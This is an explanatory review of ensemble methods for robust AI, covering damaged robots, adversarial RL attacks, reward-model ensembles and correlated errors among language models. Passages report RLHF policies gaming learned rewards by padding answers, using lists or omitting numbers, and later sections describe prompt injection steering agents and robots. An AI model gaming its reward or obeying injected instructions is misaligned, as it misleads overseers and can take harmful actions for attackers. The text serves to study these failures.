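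The next table gives the rewards for one robot, a simulated cheetah, when a force acts briefly on a joint. Values closer to zero are better.

| Force | Policy that was best without a force | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −72 | −72 |
| 100 | −84 | −84 |
| 300 | −424 | −223 |
| 500 | −670 | −284 |
| 700 | −914 | −770 |
| 900 | −1,283 | −1,238 |

The policy that did best at forces of 500 and 700 was the worst of the five without a force, so a designer who kept only the best policy from the no-force test would have discarded it. At 900, all five did badly and switching gained almost nothing. The right-hand column also assumes that the system always finds the best policy, but if it tries each policy only once, it may choose a worse one.

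The theory behind the method applies only when the best policy for the new environment was already within ε of the best in the old one and behaves identically in both. A detour around an obstacle can meet these conditions. A limp that works on three legs probably doesn't meet them, because on four legs it would be far slower than a normal gait.

A looser threshold may not help with severe damage, although one might expect it to. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) tests a varied repertoire of skills on damaged robots, using Cully and colleagues' selection method. In simulation, the repertoire beat two rival methods when an upper-leg joint failed, but when a whole leg failed, it lost to a method that keeps every skill close to optimal. On the real robot, it beat the one rival tested in every kind of damage but one, though with only two runs.

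### Which tasks allow failed trials

A repertoire of policies is useful only if the robot can safely fail a few times while finding one that works. A six-legged robot that walks badly for eight seconds loses only that time, and an arm that misses the bin when throwing a ball can try again with another. A car that comes up behind a stopped truck can't try five policies in turn. If it has a damaged tyre and can still reach an empty car park, it could test there which policy copes best.

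Small risks also add up over a search. If each trial carries a 2% chance of a fall that causes further damage, the chance of at least one such fall in eight trials is about 15%. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) points to one response, safe Bayesian optimisation, which looks for improvements while keeping within safety limits. The method's guarantees hold only under stated assumptions about how performance varies.

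Searching for a policy by trial and error helps only if the change lasts longer than the search. It can help with a missing leg but not with a gust of wind, which is over before the third trial. The robot also has to measure its own performance correctly. Cully and colleagues' robot measured its speed with one depth camera, so a faulty camera could make it choose a bad gait even if its repertoire contained good ones.

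A simulator can put a fallen robot back on its feet before each trial, but a real robot may be stuck in a ditch. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes Reset-free Trial and Error, a successor to Cully and colleagues' method. The newer method learns how the damaged robot moves and uses a tree search to choose each action. The 2026 work on leg damage also avoids resets, and it accounts for how a gait will behave when repeated, since a gait can do well in one short trial by luck.

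A robot that can model its own damage may not need a repertoire. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) searches for a new gait in a fast simulation of the damaged body, with no prior training, so the bad attempts happen in simulation rather than on the robot. But if the model of the damage is wrong, every gait found with it may be wrong too.

### Policies that no mixture can replace

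An attacker who alters a robot's observations is harder to handle than a broken leg because the attacker can change tactics. Switching between policies at random with fixed probabilities ignores what the system learns about the attacker. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) instead adjusts the probabilities after each episode.

A policy trained for the strongest possible attack is often too cautious when the attack is weak or absent. One defence is therefore to keep a small set of policies that includes a good response to every attacker. Let J(π,ν) be the expected reward of policy π against attacker ν. A set of policies dominates π if some fixed random mixture of its members earns at least J(π,ν) against every attacker ν. A policy is non-dominated if the other policies do not dominate it.

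Suppose policy A earns 10 when there is no attack and 2 under a strong attack, while policy B earns 4 and 8. Policy C, which earns 6 and 4, is redundant because tossing a coin between A and B earns 7 and 5 on average. Policy D earns 8 and 6, which no mixture of A and B can match, because matching the 8 requires using A at least two thirds of the time and matching the 6 requires using it at most one third of the time. D therefore belongs in the set, even though A is better without an attack and B is better under one. If an attacker strikes in half of all episodes, D is the best choice, averaging 7 while A and B each average 6.

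The set grows one policy at a time. Ideally, the next policy is the one that maximises

min_ω max_ν [J(π,ν) − J(ω,ν)]

where ω is a mixture of the existing policies and J(ω,ν) its average reward. This picks the policy that even the best mixture falls furthest behind against some attacker. In practice, Liu and colleagues train a new policy and an attacker together. The attacker looks for alterations under which the new policy beats the best existing one by the widest margin, and the new policy learns to earn more under those alterations. Ordinary adversarial training looks for the attack that hurts most, whereas this method looks for attacks that the current set handles poorly compared with what is possible.

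Each new policy starts from the weights of the previous one and trains for half as long as the first. This keeps total training time to about twice that of the comparison methods, but new policies may inherit weaknesses from earlier ones.

### Letting rewards choose the policy

The system begins with equal odds for all K policies and draws one for each episode. Afterwards it divides the episode's reward by the probability of having drawn that policy, and credits the others with nothing. Without the division, a policy drawn rarely would earn little credit however well it did. The new odds of each policy are proportional to

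e^(η × its total credit)

where η sets how fast the system learns. This rule is EXP3, a standard method for repeated choices with unknown and changing rewards.

Suppose five policies each start with a 20% chance of being drawn, η is 0.1, and the first policy drawn earns 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its credit is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and its new chance is e^0.4/(e^0.4 + 4), or about 27%. The other four fall to about 18% each. One good episode changes the chances only slightly, so later episodes can correct for a lucky result.

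The guarantee concerns regret, the reward the system lost by not using the best single policy in the set from the start. Over T episodes, the expected regret per episode is at most

2H√(K log K / T)

where H is the highest reward an episode can give. With five policies and 800 episodes, this is about 20% of H. Getting it down to 2% takes 80,000 episodes. The bound holds whatever the attacker does from one episode to the next, but it compares the system only with its own members. If every member crashes, the regret is zero.

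Comparing the system with all possible policies requires a second term, which is the most that any policy outside the set could gain over the best member against some attacker. Liu and colleagues prove that enough rounds of ideal training make this gap as small as desired, but their practical training has no such guarantee. Some tasks with only two states and two actions need a set of 2^H policies to come close to optimal, where H is the number of steps, so a 30-step task can need over a billion.

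An attacker can also target the rewards that guide the choice of policy. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) reviews research showing that small changes to rewards can steer two other common selection rules towards an option the attacker chooses. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025), attackers who adapted to the learner caused more regret than those who didn't. An attacker who can only alter camera images can't falsify the rewards if the system measures them independently of the camera.

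### Fixed and changing attackers

Liu and colleagues tested sets of five policies on four simulated walking robots. Their strongest attack, PA-AD, uses reinforcement learning to find the most damaging alterations. They describe an attacker who knows all five policies and assumes the system will settle on the best one, which makes this a stricter test than most in the field.

The table shows the reward under the PA-AD attack. The earlier method, WocaR, trains one policy to resist the worst case. A second comparison applies the same selection rule to three policies from WocaR and two similar methods. The last two columns show the best of 21 training runs instead of the median.

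| Robot | WocaR | Three earlier policies with selection | Non-dominated set | WocaR, best run | Non-dominated set, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,579 | 2,627 | 2,896 | 3,284 | 3,057 |
| Walker2d | 2,722 | 3,158 | 5,803 | 4,239 | 6,052 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,269 | 4,328 | 4,411 | 4,579 | 4,533 |
| Ant | 3,164 | 3,246 | 4,312 | 4,273 | 4,406 |

Selection among the three earlier policies added little except in Walker2d, so the available policies limit how much a selection rule can help. The non-dominated set did better in all four tasks, though its small lead in HalfCheetah could be due to chance. Without an attack, its reward was also higher than WocaR's, by between 1% (Hopper) and 52% (Walker2d).

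The non-dominated set has less of an advantage when only the best runs are compared. The best WocaR policy beat the best set in Hopper and HalfCheetah and came close in Ant. In those tasks, much of the set's advantage is protection against an unlucky training run, which Hans and Udluft's pole-balancing ensembles also offered. Walker2d is the exception, although an appendix gives the set a median of only 4,239 there. That figure and its margin are identical to those for WocaR's best run in the same table, so it is probably a copying error.

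Against fixed attackers, the system found its best policy within 800 episodes, which for a car could mean 800 drives under attack. This is much slower than Cully and colleagues' eight trials, partly because EXP3 is designed to handle attackers who change over time.

In the tests with changing attackers, PA-AD switched on and off while the Ant robot walked, either at regular intervals of 100 to 1,000 episodes or with a random chance of switching every 50 episodes. The system earned a higher average reward than two single robust policies throughout. Its odds of choosing each policy shifted noticeably after each regular switch, which suggests that different policies suited the periods with and without an attack. But the timing of these attacks did not depend on the odds. An attacker that tracked which policy was becoming more likely to be chosen, and then targeted it, would be a harder test.

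PA-AD may also no longer be a strong enough attack for testing defences. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, whose attack did so much damage in Breakout, argues that PA-AD falls short of the best possible attack because it ignores earlier steps.

### The opponent that lies down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained adversarial policies for contests between simulated humanoids. In one contest, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had trained by self-play against earlier versions of its opponent. The attacker couldn't see the runner's weights, but could train a new blocker against the runner for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the runner's own training.

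The new blocker fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner usually lost its balance without any contact. This blocker won 86% of contests, compared with 47% for a normal one. Gleave and colleagues then replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The masked runner beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time, but a normal blocker now beat it 78% of the time.

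These two runners make a natural repertoire because each does well against the style of opponent that usually beats the other. If an opponent keeps to one style, the system can find the right runner by trying both. If the opponent can choose between the two styles, the system can still win about 43% of contests against either by using the sighted runner 66% of the time and the masked one otherwise. Against its worse opponent, the sighted runner alone wins 14% and the masked one 22%. Gleave and colleagues didn't test this mixture, and an attacker could train a third blocker against it.

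In another of their experiments, a runner given extra training against the adversarial blocker lost to it only about 10% of the time. Repeating the attack on the retrained runner produced a new blocker that tripped it by lying in its path and won at least as often as the first had. The new blocker also beat the original runner, so keeping both runners and switching between them would have failed against this one opponent.

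### Many opponents in training, one policy in use

Designers can also use diversity only in training, by having one policy practise against many opponents. The policy they deploy is still a single point of failure, so the results show how to build a stronger ensemble member but provide little direct evidence about ensembles themselves.

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, trained robots against adversaries that added small disturbances to every action. If a single adversary always pushes from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may topple when the pushing stops. With several adversaries, drawn at random for each episode, leaning one way no longer works.

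The next table gives average rewards in new simulations with altered friction. The last column is for robots that trained with randomly varied friction and body mass. All versions had the same total amount of practice.

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
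| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against three adversaries gave better results than training against one in every task, by a clear margin in Hopper and a very small one in Ant. With more than three, Hopper results roughly levelled off and then declined, possibly because each adversary got too little training to be a useful opponent.

Vinitsky and colleagues also swapped adversaries between training runs. A robot trained against one adversary coped well with it but very badly with those from other runs, while robots trained against three coped with nearly all of them. If several robots trained against single adversaries voted on each action, the vote would probably fail, because most of them would be unprepared for any given adversary. Choosing a member by its results could still find the one trained against that adversary.

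*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) used a harder test, in which an attacker trains a new opponent against the finished policy. In a simple game of laser tag, attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to start beating policies trained by self-play. Training the policy against 80 opponents almost doubled the number of steps attackers needed but took 81 times as much computation. In a second game, two opponents were enough, and adding more brought no clear benefit.

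Attackers trained for 50 million steps beat the population-trained laser-tag policies on average. Their results against the self-play policies got worse over the same period, apparently because the attackers' training became unstable. Czempin and Gleave can therefore claim that training against a population delays an attack, but not that it protects a policy from an attacker that trains for long enough.

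Newer work mostly agrees. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training against populations made policies for the fighting game Street Fighter harder to exploit, but newly trained opponents could still exploit them. *PoolFlip* (2025) reports that policies for defending a computer network usually fail against attackers they didn't face in training, and trains them against a growing pool of attackers. *DiffFP* (2025) notes that training against populations takes extra computation, is sensitive to tuning and brings diminishing returns as the populations grow.

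Training against adversaries also has to match the setting. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied attacks that work through a neutral third party. A retraining defence stopped these attacks when one attacker faced one victim, their interests were opposed, and the defender had prior knowledge, but road traffic meets none of those conditions.

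## Language models: errors shared by separately trained systems

Language models from different companies may share errors that come from similar training texts or from rewards with the same fault. An ensemble of these models still looks promising, because competing companies choose their own texts, network designs and rewards. Separately trained Atari policies also share weaknesses, but their training varies less, since policies for one game all practise it with the same score as their reward.

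### A reward learned from comparisons

A language model is a policy whose observation is the text so far and whose action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Pretraining teaches it to predict the tokens in a huge collection of text. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the reward has to be learned too. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns scores r₁ and r₂ such that

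P(people prefer answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₁ − r₂))

An answer that scores one point more than its rival should therefore win 73% of comparisons. The language model then writes answers of its own and adjusts its weights to maximise

average reward − λ · KL(π‖π₀)

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from its starting version π₀, and λ sets the penalty for moving.

Training steers the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates. For example, if people slightly preferred longer summaries, the reward model may reward length itself, and the policy learns to pad. Every policy trained on that reward model has the same incentive, so a vote among five of them may not remove the padding. As training continues, the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers levels off and then falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

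### Five reward models, one policy

In 2023, two groups tried to prevent this with ensembles of reward models. The reward models score answers, and a single policy learns from the combined score. That policy then runs alone, so it is still a single point of failure.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label the training comparisons and judge the results. They fine-tuned five much smaller reward models from the same pretrained network on the same comparisons, using different seeds. They then combined the five models' scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

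Suppose four members give a padded answer 1 point and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give a plain answer 1.5. The padded answer wins on the mean, by 2 to 1.5. Its lowest score is 1, so it loses under the second rule. The variance of its scores is 4, so with a penalty weight of 0.5 it gets 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0 and loses under the third rule too. But if all five members gave it 6, it would win under every rule.

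One set of tests used best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward models pick one. With n up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average for a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement. The two cautious rules avoided over-optimisation, but the mean did not when labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered the final score considerably. Ensembles of four or five reward models gave most of the benefit.

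These results probably overstate the protection. The gold model is also a neural network, so if it overrates long answers as the small models do, the experiment doesn't count padding as a fault.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on human comparisons and varied the pretraining seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They pretrained five networks at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each network five times. The reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but ranked different answers highest. At the largest size, two reward models with different pretraining seeds ranked the same summary highest out of 64 only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two that shared a pretraining seed.

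The table shows how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy, according to a still larger reward model. The ensembles used the mean.

| Size of each reward model (weights) | One reward model | Five, different fine-tuning seeds | Five, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

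Different pretraining seeds gained more than twice as much as different fine-tuning seeds. The advantage was smaller for a dialogue assistant.

Reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty was a harder test for the ensembles. When the smallest reward models trained the dialogue assistant, relaxing the penalty cut the judge's score from a best of 1.43 to −0.35 with one reward model and from 1.50 to 0.04 with an ensemble using different fine-tuning seeds, but only from 1.75 to 1.22 with an ensemble using different pretraining seeds. With the largest reward models and the weakest penalty, the two kinds of ensemble scored within 0.1 points of each other. The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it may have shared their errors. Evaluation by a separate language model that was not trained on those comparisons showed more over-optimisation.

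### Habits that every reward model liked

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for habits the policies had picked up in training. In the human comparisons, about 8% of the assistant's answers were lists, among both the preferred and the rejected answers. After a policy was trained on the ensemble with different pretraining seeds, about half of its answers were lists. The same happened with policies trained separately on three of the five members. Policies trained for the general quality of their summaries wrote summaries twice as long and copied longer passages. With every member of the ensemble, policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes.

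The policies trained on single reward models are the closest thing in this experiment to an ensemble of policies. Although their reward models were pretrained separately, all the factuality policies learned to leave out numbers, so a vote among them could hardly have restored the missing numbers.

Disagreement between reward models is a useful warning near the examples they learned from. Far from those examples, the models may all extrapolate the same slight preference in the same way. Training moves the policy into those regions because it finds high scores there. Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles practically eliminate over-optimisation. That conclusion holds for their artificial setting, but Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments are better evidence about human preferences.

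Later work mostly reduced the computation that reward ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three heads on one reward model and reached about the same gold score as three complete reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other approaches, including adapters and averaging the weights of several reward models into one. These methods share a pretrained network, so they lose the diversity that comes from separate pretraining, which had helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests.

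### Measuring shared mistakes

Models from different companies usually differ in more than their random seeds. Their rate of agreement alone doesn't show whether their errors differ too, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong, and measured how often the two picked the same wrong option. If a question has k options and wrong answers are random, the two match with probability 1/(k − 1). One data set, from the Helm leaderboard, had 71 models and four options per question, so chance agreement was 33%. The other, from Hugging Face, had 349 models and usually ten options, which put chance agreement at about 13%. The observed averages were 60% and 42%. Subtracting chance and dividing by the most that agreement could exceed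 it gives

(0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.40 and (0.42 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13) ≈ 0.34

where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means that the models always make the same mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used all the questions and built on an older measure called error consistency:

(c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. For two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, c_exp is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). This measure treats any two wrong answers as agreement, even if they differ. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, replaces c_obs with the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. The expected agreement becomes

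p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) · m

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and m is the average of 1/(k − 1) over the questions.

Suppose two models answer four-option questions with full confidence, and each is right 80% of the time. Both are right on 70% of questions and both are wrong on 10%. Error consistency is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, regardless of which wrong options they choose. CAPA is 0.42 if the models always pick the same wrong option and 0.13 if they never do. The difference matters when models vote, because a few correct votes can still win if the wrong votes are split among different options.

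### Company, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much each shared feature adds to agreement on wrong answers, with the other recorded features held constant.

| Feature of the pair | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Same base architecture | not available | +7.6 points |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.6 points | +5.0 points |

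On Helm, how often two models agreed when both were wrong depended far more on their accuracy than on whether they came from the same company. Two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both missed, and two stronger ones did so for about 74%. The estimates are less certain than they look, because they treat each pair as a separate observation although every model appears in dozens or hundreds of pairs.

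Models from different companies can also make the same errors. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A designer who chose these two for diversity would have gained almost nothing.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. On two large sets of questions, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly with question difficulty, so the trend doesn't seem to arise just because strong models fail only on hard or misleading questions, where anyone would make the same error. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis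 suggested that an unusual architecture may not add much diversity. Goel and colleagues don't claim to know what causes the trend.

A language model that selects among an ensemble's answers could also favour the members most like itself. When Goel and colleagues used language models to judge free-text answers, the judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

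Kim and colleagues simulated hiring to illustrate the practical effect. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews, but about 20% received none. Some of them may have suited no job, so some rejections may have been correct.

### Votes among models in 2026

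Studies from 2026 mostly find the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) asked language models to choose the better of two answers. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight model was only 0.07.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) corrects votes for correlated errors in the same way as the earlier formula for averages. N votes whose errors have an average correlation of ρ carry about as much information as

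N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At 0.42, five votes count as 1.9, and no number of members can count as more than 2.4. At 0.07, five votes count as 3.9. A designer might therefore gain by adding a weaker model with different errors, provided that it isn't wrong too often. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), where small models estimated unknown quantities, the correlation between models was 0.59, so 30 members counted as only 1.65.

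A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although this comparison slightly favours the single model because it was chosen as the best using scores from the same test. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but when models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If 15 independent voters were each right 75% of the time, their majority would be right 98% of the time.

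In *ClinEdge* (2026), seven systems worked on 32 difficult medical cases. Pairs of systems agreed on 74.4% of outcomes, compared with the 66.8% expected if their failures were independent, which gives an error consistency of only about 0.23. But all seven failed on 11 cases, and no method that picks one of their answers could have succeeded on those.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a stricter baseline that accounts for each model's tendency to favour certain option positions. GPT-4.1 still shared more wrong answers with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 than chance would explain. The excess with Claude Opus 4.7 could have been due to chance, since there were only 12 questions that both models got wrong.

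The main exception is *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which measured how far models' responses deviated from a reference on 62 tasks. Claude's and Gemini's deviations had a correlation of only 0.12, while the correlations within a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. This is some evidence that strong models can differ, but two responses can deviate equally far in different directions, so the correlations don't measure how often the models make the same mistake.

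Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analysed 174,384 accept-or-reject votes from 28 models. They estimated the correlations between the models' errors from half of the test cases and used them to predict committees' losses on the other half. These predictions explained 96.7% of the variation in losses, compared with 84.0% for predictions made by assuming independent errors. A designer can therefore measure the correlations in advance, at least when the new cases resemble the old ones.

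If a team contains several models from one family, a simple remedy for their shared errors is to give each family one vote. Suppose four of seven members come from one company and make the same mistake, while the other three come from three different companies and are right. The mistake wins four to three if each model has a vote, but loses three to one if each family does. *Hidden Clones* (2026) shows that this can help when families differ in size, each is usually right, and errors are more alike within families than between them. The leading models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* did not meet the last condition. Errors were no more alike among Gemini models than between models from different companies, so there is little reason to expect that grouping those models by company would have helped.

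### Attacks on agents that act

A language-model agent uses tools, such as a browser or a robot's motors, and takes many steps to finish a task. It is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Suppose five agents built on different models read the same web page and vote on what to do next. The attacker has to write one text that gets three of them to vote for the same harmful action.

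*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which resistance varied widely between model families of similar ability. This gives some reason for optimism, since an attack that works on one family may well fail on another. But the competition tested agents one at a time, and an attacker who knew the whole team would search for a text that works on several of them.

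*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested simulated robots that act over several steps. When one call to a language model chose the actions of two robots, an instruction hidden in the first robot's observation affected the second in 60% of cases. Separate calls reduced this to zero, but they didn't protect a robot whose own observation contained the instruction. Every member of a voting ensemble is in that position if they all read the same page containing such an instruction. Showing each member different sources would reduce the problem, but then the members may disagree only because they have different information.

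*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) placed one to six malicious members in networks of seven agents that worked on tasks such as school mathematics. The networks often coped with more than two malicious members, the most that classical theory allows in a group of seven. It probably helps that agents can check a proposed solution to a mathematics problem, but they often can't check whether deleting a file or sending an email was right. The attackers also controlled only some of the members, whereas a prompt injection can reach all of them.

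### From single answers to many steps

Question-answering tests are good evidence that models from different companies do not fail independently. They are much less informative about how often a team of agents would choose the same wrong action. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, so when models are wrong, they often pick the same answer. An agent usually has many more possible actions, so wrong votes may scatter more. But two agents can also describe equally good plans in different words, and the combiner must recognise these as votes for the same plan.

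Even in a finished run, it is difficult to identify the step where an agent went wrong. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), four OpenAI models tried to do this for 70 runs, and all four chose the same step in only 8. The two GPT-6 models agreed with each other far more often than with the older GPT-5.5 and o3. Some of the disagreement was random, since the older models often changed their answers when asked again.

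Errors also affect later steps in a run. If a team of agents deletes the wrong file at step 10, all its members face the result at step 11, including those that voted against it. Sometimes they can notice and repair the mistake, but a test with one answer per question doesn't measure that ability.

How often a team of models fails a task depends on how its errors are spread across tasks as well as on its error rate. Suppose the team's vote is wrong at 1% of steps, each task takes 50 steps, and any wrong step makes the task fail. If the errors are independent, the team fails about 39% of tasks. If they are all in the same 1% of tasks, the team fails only those tasks, but it is wrong from the first step. A test made up of separate questions can measure the error rate per step, but it can't show which of these failure rates to expect.
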